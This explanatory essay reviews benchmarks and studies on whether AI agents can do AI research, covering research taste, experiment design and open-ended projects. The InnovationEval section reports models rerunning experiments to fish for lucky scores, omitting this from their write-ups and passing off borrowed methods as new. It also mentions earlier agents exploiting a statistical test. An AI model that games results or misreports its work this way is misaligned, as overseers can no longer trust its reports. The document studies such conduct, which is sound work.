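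The compute multiplier measures taste as savings in computing time. It is the number of hours the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needed, where the score is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert finishes with 100 points after 40 hours and a model reaches 100 points after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model finishes with 80 points after 40 hours and the expert passed 80 points after 10, the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

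The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary greatly between tasks, but all of it is above 1. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets their average run against the best human attempt. It may also put the human experts at a disadvantage, because they had to describe experiments precisely enough for the coding agent without writing any code. An AI monitor sent back about one in nine of their proposals, usually for being too vague. But rejected proposals used no computing time, and the experts got better at writing proposals over time.

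### Why the savings grew faster than the scores

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how quickly a run reached them. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 on this measure, which they call the performance multiplier, and the best expert's solution scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
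| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier, calculated from the same runs, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

They differ because of diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gets the first 90 points in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the last 10 points. A model that finishes with 90 points has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If the next model finishes with 100 points, its multiplier is 1, which is four times as high, although its result is only 11% better. Returns also diminish above the expert's level. A model that reaches 100 points in 17 hours has a multiplier of about 2.3, but it may then find further gains as hard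 to make as the expert did and finish with only 114.

If the score rises as a power *a* of computing time, a model with a compute multiplier of m finishes with m^a times the expert's score. For Opus 5.5, 2.30^a = 1.14, so *a* is about 0.16. Doubling the compute multiplier then raises the final score by about 12%, and doubling the score takes about six doublings of the multiplier. At 3.0 months per doubling, that is about 19 months, not far from the measured 14.6. Early models were far enough behind to be on the steep part of the curve, where the score is closer to proportional to computing time.

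Even if AI's research taste doubles every three months, its discoveries in these runs did not get anywhere near twice as good. But a skeptic can't use the small difference in final scores to dismiss the compute multiplier, because extra computing power also brings small gains. If the formula holds, giving the expert 2.3 times as many hours would also have raised the score by only about 14%, yet AI companies are spending vast sums to get more computing power. When computing power limits research, a model that reaches the same result in half the time frees the other half for another experiment.

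### Habits, originality and hidden scores

The compute multiplier combines designing experiments with interpreting their results, and models seem to be worse at interpretation. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance between runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

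Fable 5.1 still had a higher multiplier than the experts (1.72, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 3.70), so its proposals were apparently good enough to make up for this. But the designers chose tasks with fast scoring and little random noise, which limits the harm from careless interpretation. Mistaking luck for progress would do more harm in a project with noisy results.

Some of these habits may be easy to change. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It began writing down numerical predictions before seeing results and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

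Good researchers can also save time by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the runs. The simplest method is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that method's accuracy and the maximum that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap in October 2030, a much slower pace than doubling every three months.

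Most real research doesn't come with a score the researcher can look up after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A skeptic would expect this, but the evidence is weak. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt the version with hidden scores, so they might have lost half their efficiency too.

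People who talk about taste often also mean originality. An AI classifier compared 540 of the models' final submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, with the published literature and found no new components. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one chip with a clear target apparently doesn't call for new ideas, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better at having them, and a skeptic can't use it to prove that models only recombine what people have invented.

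### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested a smaller judgment, choosing what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Across the 129 moments, Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

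It would be natural to read 51% as a sign that the model had caught up, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Suppose that a model and a researcher are equally good, so that their suggestions vary in quality in the same way. At randomly chosen moments, each would win half the time. Now take only the moments at which the researcher's choice was in the worse half of that researcher's usual range. Half of the model's suggestions come from the better half of the range and always win, and the rest win half the time:

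0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

In this case parity would be 75%, or higher if the detours were worse than that, as they may well have been. By this measure, Opus 4.5 was well below the researchers' level, and Mythos Preview was probably still somewhat below it.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This comparison is also unfair, but in the researcher's favor. By the same calculation, an equally good model would win 25% of the time if those moments came from the better half of the researcher's range. The two results are roughly consistent, and both suggest that models were a little worse than Anthropic's researchers at this in the spring of 2026.

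The judge is a weakness of the test. It had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of the model's, and it may have been biased toward suggestions that sounded like its own. This matters less for the rise from 51% to 64%, since a bias toward Claude should help both models about equally. The rise is good evidence that models are getting better at deciding what to try next, but it covers only five months and isn't evidence about who should choose the problem.

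### Judging which research is worth doing

Nobody can carry out every rejected project to see how it would have ended. The tests that come closest to measuring problem choice therefore compare models' judgments with some human verdict, such as expert opinions, citations, journal decisions or the papers a field later published.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' judgments of AI safety research proposals with those of experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them on a five-point scale. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that a confident researcher scored at least two points higher. Other researchers agree with that researcher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the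 others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Opus 5, which had roughly matched the experts on TasteVal.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from models failing to follow the instructions, not from a lack of judgment. But 69% is still below 77%, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points.

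*TastyBench* used citations instead of opinions. It took 38 papers from early 2024, all on training language models by reinforcement learning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. Models then saw the core idea of each paper and judged the papers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. But nobody tested how well people could do it, so the result can't show that models have worse taste than researchers. A paper's citations also depend on its authors' fame, its publicity and how easily others can build on it, none of which a reader can learn from a summary of the idea.

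Another test is whether models anticipate what researchers will do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the work that four research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far short of matching their concrete approaches. This comparison counts a good idea against a model if nobody else had it, so it is a better test of whether a model's ideas resemble the field's than of whether they would improve the field.

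Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave models short pitches based on published papers and asked them to guess which of four tiers of journal had accepted each one. The pitches contained only the research question and its theoretical framing, without the methods or results, so this was close to a pure test of problem choice. Random guessing would score 25%. In management research, 11 leading general models averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote among 48 journal editors and board members scored 41.6%. A small open model scored 59.2% after being trained on the publication outcomes of 4,479 earlier papers, which took about an hour on a single chip.

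The 31.1% figure understates the general models' ability. When Gong and colleagues showed them two pitches at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the one from the more prestigious tier 77.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a specially trained GPT-4.1. Much of the general models' trouble with four tiers came from rating papers too highly, and six of the 11 never put any paper in the lowest tier.

The trained models learned what journals accept, which is only partly the same as what is good, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. Journals' standards also change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, while the same model trained on newer papers scored 58.3%. Still, these results challenge the view that taste is too subtle for a model to learn from examples. An AI company could train a model on its own records of which projects it approved and which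 of those succeeded.

### SnyderBench

In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested experiment design and problem choice separately. Its benchmark, SnyderBench, compares models with the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's advisor. Hall and Myers showed 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and had each model write 15 proposals for studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which study's design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach people more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

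Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026 onward, they preferred almost every leading model's designs to Snyder's, largely because the models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history substitutes for a controlled trial. But the graders still considered the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

The result for designs slightly overstates the models' ability. Snyder had to use data that existed, while a proposal can describe an ideal source that turns out to be missing or unusable. Many of his papers are also decades old, and the models could draw on what political scientists have learned about study design since. Even so, the pattern fits TasteVal's, and it comes from a field with no automatic scoring.

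The result for questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science means anything apart from who asked it. Disagreement alone is weak grounds for that conclusion, because graders can disagree often and still show a preference on average. Suppose each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 65% of the time. Two graders will agree on a given pair only about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), barely more than by chance, but over hundreds of pairs the preference for Snyder's questions would be clear. SnyderBench can therefore support the claim that models ask worse questions on average, but not a judgment about any particular question.

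### What can be tested when experts disagree

Disagreement limits how high anyone can score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher identifies it with probability q, and that the researchers make their mistakes independently. The chance that two of them agree is

q² + (1 − q)²

When Baig and colleagues first collected scores, researchers agreed about 53% of the time. This gives q ≈ 0.62, so even a judge with perfect taste would match a researcher's choice only 62% of the time. A model exactly as good as the researchers would match it 53% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that rate from guessing would take more than 2,000 independent comparisons. Someone running a study with a hundred pairs would probably conclude that neither the model nor the researchers had taste.

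Baig and colleagues dealt with this by having researchers discuss each proposal in pairs and revise their scores. Keeping only the revised judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about raised agreement to 68%. Requiring a two-point gap and including pairs from different questions brought it to 77%. On the same assumptions, q is 0.87, and Fable 5's score of 60% means it found the better proposal about 64% of the time. But the benchmark now includes only cases where one proposal is clearly better, at least to one confident researcher, and leaves out the close cases, where a lab may need taste most.

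The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases someone had misread the proposal, the text or the instructions were unclear, or one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix those problems. In another 23% the researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and the way to settle that is to run the experiment. In 21% they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and no experiment can tell them which weights to use. (The remaining cases had other causes.)

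High agreement also doesn't prove that the experts are right, because the formula assumes that their mistakes are independent. In the 2000s, most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks. A benchmark based on their preferences would have shown high agreement and given low scores to the people who turned out to be right about neural networks.

Disagreement about values is less of an obstacle in AI research automation than in political science or AI safety. An AI company mostly wants models that can do more for the same cost, and it finds out within months whether a new training method helps. It could test problem choice directly. Senior researchers and a model would each pick 20 projects from the same long list, the same agents would carry out all of them on equal budgets, and the company would count how many results from each set it used in its next model. Agents can run small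 experiments for a few hundred dollars, so this test would cost less than it would have two years ago. It would still miss projects that take years to prove useful, and a skeptic's claim about taste in choosing those may stay untestable for as long as anyone needs the answer.

### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that AI can't design experiments as efficiently as human experts is wrong when the problem is given, the experiments are small and progress is easy to measure. The lower end of TasteVal's confidence interval is close to parity, so models may not be much better than experts, but a skeptic can no longer say they are clearly worse. Nobody has yet shown the same for experiments that use thousands of chips.

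The case is less clear for interpretation. Models have worse statistical habits than good researchers, but they still won in TasteVal. A skeptic can reasonably predict that these habits will matter more in longer and noisier projects, where agents have to decide what to believe without a score to check against.

The claim that AI is worse than experts at choosing problems still stands, and three kinds of evidence favor it: models agree too little with safety researchers, their proposals miss the concrete approaches that fields went on to take, and graders find their political science questions less valuable. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about experiments because it only measures how far models are from human opinion or practice. The stronger claim, that models can't learn this judgment by training on examples, looks doubtful after the journal study. Whether AI can have original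 ideas as good as an expert's remains open, since neither AI nor the experts had any original ideas in TasteVal.

A skeptic who falls back on problem choice is therefore narrowing a claim that skeptics already made. This is honest if she concedes that experiment design is no longer the obstacle and lowers her estimate of how much work AI will leave undone. Suppose she once thought that tasks requiring taste made up 20% of research work, including 5% for choosing problems. By Amdahl's law, AI could speed up research by at most 5 times before the concession and at most 20 times after it. If she kept her old forecast after giving up most of the reason for it, she would in substance be moving the goalposts, even though "taste" always included problem choice.

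She might answer that choosing problems matters far more than the time it takes. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for the next model or two, but Anthropic thereby concedes that the rare ideas matter.

The two sides also disagree about how long the remaining gap will last. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a multiplier of 0.12 on TasteVal, and within a year its successor reached 2.30. An optimist expects problem choice to improve as quickly. The skeptic's best counterargument is that labs can generate thousands of automatically scored experiments to train on, while examples of well-chosen problems are scarce, take a long time to confirm, and mostly reflect what people already thought.

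## Second point of disagreement: whether agents can carry a research project from question to result

The tests of research taste mostly measure one kind of judgment, or give the model a score to improve. A whole project requires hundreds of judgments that depend on one another, so an agent that usually chooses well can still lose a week to an early mistake. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues argue that agents can't yet do open-ended research, in which nobody has fixed the hypotheses, the method or the standard of success in advance. Agents have finished long research projects on their own, but in the most impressive cases they had a fixed measure of success to improve.

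### Projects with a score to improve

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The problem came from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? Anthropic measured progress between two reference points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The result for any method is the share of the gap that it recovers:

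share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of agents, which Anthropic describes only as powered by Claude, recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing power.

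Anthropic cautions that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could choose their own hypotheses and methods, but they could always check whether an idea had raised the score. The transfer problem matters because a lab wants methods that work on its largest models, and the agents could not tell from the score whether theirs would.

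A second example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models, each with eight powerful chips and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600, so an agent that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap.

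| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |

Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days, and about half of its improvement came after the first 24 hours. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took their own crashes as proof that it didn't work. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

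No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that tricks from such a contest would help train real models. Results also varied a lot between runs. For most models, the company started at least three runs and continued the best one if it looked promising after a day, so the table shows what a model can do with some luck.

To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds, under a rule that left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect introduced constraints like this because models in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The agents' success therefore depended partly on people who had already learned how agents cheat at this task.

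### The shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classify the weak-to-strong project and the nanoGPT speedrun as verifiable tasks. They wanted to test agents on research that no program can score. Other developers have done this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

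In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers under submission to NeurIPS. The question in one was whether researchers can describe a language model's persona as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights. The task in the other was to build a detector that warns users of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, when new data differs from the old in a way that makes the predictions much less accurate.

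The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 in credit for model calls, additional credit for computing power, and access to the open web. They could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
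| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves, including rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered this question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The papers' authors were also impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

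After that, the agents showed poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and drew broad conclusions. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector using the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". He gave some credit to a simpler detector the agent had built, but its score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

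The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They reran individual experiments, but neither agent abandoned its dead-end approach and started again, although it had the time and could have given the problem to a fresh copy of itself.

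The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their credit, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules it accepted at the start. The Personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

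Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating and found nothing significant. The agents began with claims that would have made more attractive papers and abandoned them when the results were negative.

To check whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found and used a real dataset, a clear improvement, but it again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and made no novel contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

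### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample. Even if agents succeeded at 30% of such projects, the chance the median collaborator gave in advance, they would fail at both 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Kirgis and colleagues answer that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that grading in this depth takes experts days. The low scores also strengthen their case, since neither paper came close to acceptance. But all five runs used the same two questions, which may be unusually hard for agents. The team acknowledges that its findings might not apply to incremental research that requires less creativity.

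The graders can also be accused of bias, since they knew an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to the question, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of the core team are also publicly known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team discloses all this and says it wants people who disagree with it to help run future evaluations. It also replies that the papers were bad enough for the bias not to matter, and it has released what it can so that other experts can judge. The papers also broke the page limit and the agents' own reviewer kept rejecting them, which supports the team's reply without relying on the graders. The AI reviewers were more lenient, though. They mostly returned a "weak reject", and one tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognize good research or reject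 most things.

The scaffold may be a bigger problem. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argued that keeping track of time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough depend on the software as well as the model. Two thirds of the surveyed collaborators also thought that a weak scaffold might explain a failure. OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions, and the workaround lost some of the agent's accumulated context 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The team replies that the two papers were about equally poor despite this difference, and that Codex produced similar failures. After the pilots, the team had also asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made a mistake much like the one it was supposed to fix, making sweeping changes based on single examples.

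These replies are good but not conclusive, because some members of this team once saw a change of scaffold nearly double a model's score on CORE-Bench. Better software could easily stop an agent from exceeding a page limit or quitting early, but it is less obvious how it would stop one from testing a broad claim on six convenient examples.

The agents also had only six days, much less than the original authors had. Kirgis and colleagues think extra time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, since the agents left money unspent and each had to answer only one of a paper's questions. But the agents had to submit something and could not report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

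The objection about the models' age is harder to answer. On the nanoGPT speedrun, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models in the shadow evaluations. On TasteVal, the test of experiment design, Opus 5.5 used computing time almost three times as efficiently as Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they report that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities at frontier AI research. Outsiders may therefore be unable to test what Anthropic's own researchers use.

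### InnovationEval

Epoch AI tested agents on an open-ended search with a numerical result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to invent a new way to train a language model after its main training. The target was a human-written paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

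Only GPT-5.6 Sol made any progress; Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

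Both models nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. If a useless method's results vary in a bell curve around the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, which can look like a discovery. Transcripts show that the models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed mechanisms as new.

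Prime Intellect had learned to block this same weakness with its eight fixed seeds. The shadow evaluations found no such behavior, perhaps because those agents were writing for a reviewer and had no single number to raise. A lab that delegates research needs to know whether its agents are trying to raise a single number or writing for a reviewer.

InnovationEval has its own selection problem, because it compares agents with one published method that worked, and most attempts to invent a training method fail. If Epoch AI had given 3,000 GPU-hours to a random human team, it might well have fallen short of SDPO too. The score of 15% is good evidence that these agents couldn't match one success, but it doesn't show how they compare with ordinary researchers. Owen and Bye also say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done, and that progress has been exceptionally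 fast.

### Whether ideas are the bottleneck

Some people at the labs say that ideas are what humans still contribute. One employee quoted by Anthropic said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. If ideas were all that models lacked, a model that already knew a good idea should be able to turn it into a result.

Owen and Bye could test this because newer models came out before they finished. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra partly reimplemented SDPO without saying so and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it, got several negative results and gave up. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

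Fable 5.1 had an idea that people had already shown to work, but concluded from its own experiments that the idea was no good. Opus 4.8 similarly began with hypotheses that experts found reasonable and rejected them on thin evidence. These failures are hard to explain if agents lack only ideas. They are also hard to blame on weak programming, because agents handled the engineering well in the shadow evaluations. The nanoGPT runs are consistent with this, since the models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them.

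Suppose a method works, but a small experiment has only a 40% chance of showing it. An agent that runs the experiment once will discard the method 60% of the time. If it runs three independent experiments and keeps the method when any of them succeeds, it will discard it only 22% of the time (0.6³). Repeating experiments takes more computing time and produces more false alarms, so a good researcher has to know which ideas deserve a second chance. In the shadow evaluations, the agents gave too few second chances to their best ideas and too many to their worst ones, so telling them to be more persistent would fix only the first problem.

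The evidence is still limited. People also struggle to reproduce a method from its description, because papers leave out important details, and a model's memory of a paper may be patchy. But a skeptic who says that agents lack ideas should probably say instead that agents can't reliably tell a failed idea from a failed test of it. This requirement isn't new, since Owen's interviewees already expected interpretation to be hard to automate.

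### Newer models on ordinary research work

None of these experiments used Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person would have had to reject or revise every piece of work.

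The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. This is another error of interpretation, and it is dangerous because the code ran correctly and the conclusion sounded like a discovery.

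Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the newer models, and neither met the employee standard. These tasks are much smaller than the projects in the shadow evaluations, so the result makes it less likely that the newest models could complete such projects reliably. But the exercise doesn't test this directly, and a model that fails at designing charts could still be good at machine learning research. The standard also does not seem impossible to meet, since Fable 5.1 usually got one basic chart-making task right on the first try, and Epoch AI had already removed it from the set for that reason.

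### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's figures give a very different impression from the rejected papers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Leading a task under supervision is also much less than working alone on a question for six days and producing a paper.

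Anthropic put Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. Anthropic calls a task open-ended when the engineer has no clear specification and doesn't know what the answer will look like. In its example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Everyone could see whether the crashes had stopped, however, and the 76% probably includes a lot of work like this, where the method is open-ended but the result is easy to check.

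Claude has improved even more on tasks where the goal is fully fixed. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

METR's estimate provides an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times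 as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation it offers is that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2. Without the extra help from AI, it would have risen only to 1.2, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). This figure is rough because it rests on a guess, but it is substantial.

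Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

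METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that supports the same conclusion. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Fable 5 made people much faster at a task with a clear measure of success, even though it could not produce a useful innovation by itself in InnovationEval.

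### How far research can speed up while open-ended projects fail

These results are compatible because a shadow evaluation tests whether an agent can work without a researcher, and a lab can benefit from agents long before they can do that. A supervisor who looked at the TabPFN project on its first evening could have told the agent to use real data and go back to its best idea. The evaluation rightly forbids such advice, but a lab is free to give it.

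Unsupervised agents that usually fail can still save time if people can check their work quickly. If checking each attempt takes c hours and the chance of success is q, a researcher spends an average of c/q hours per success. Suppose a project would take the researcher 100 hours to do alone, and an agent succeeds at one attempt in five. If each check takes 5 hours, the researcher spends 5/0.2 = 25 hours per success, a quarter of the time. If each check takes 30 hours, the researcher spends 150 hours, more than the project would take without the agent.

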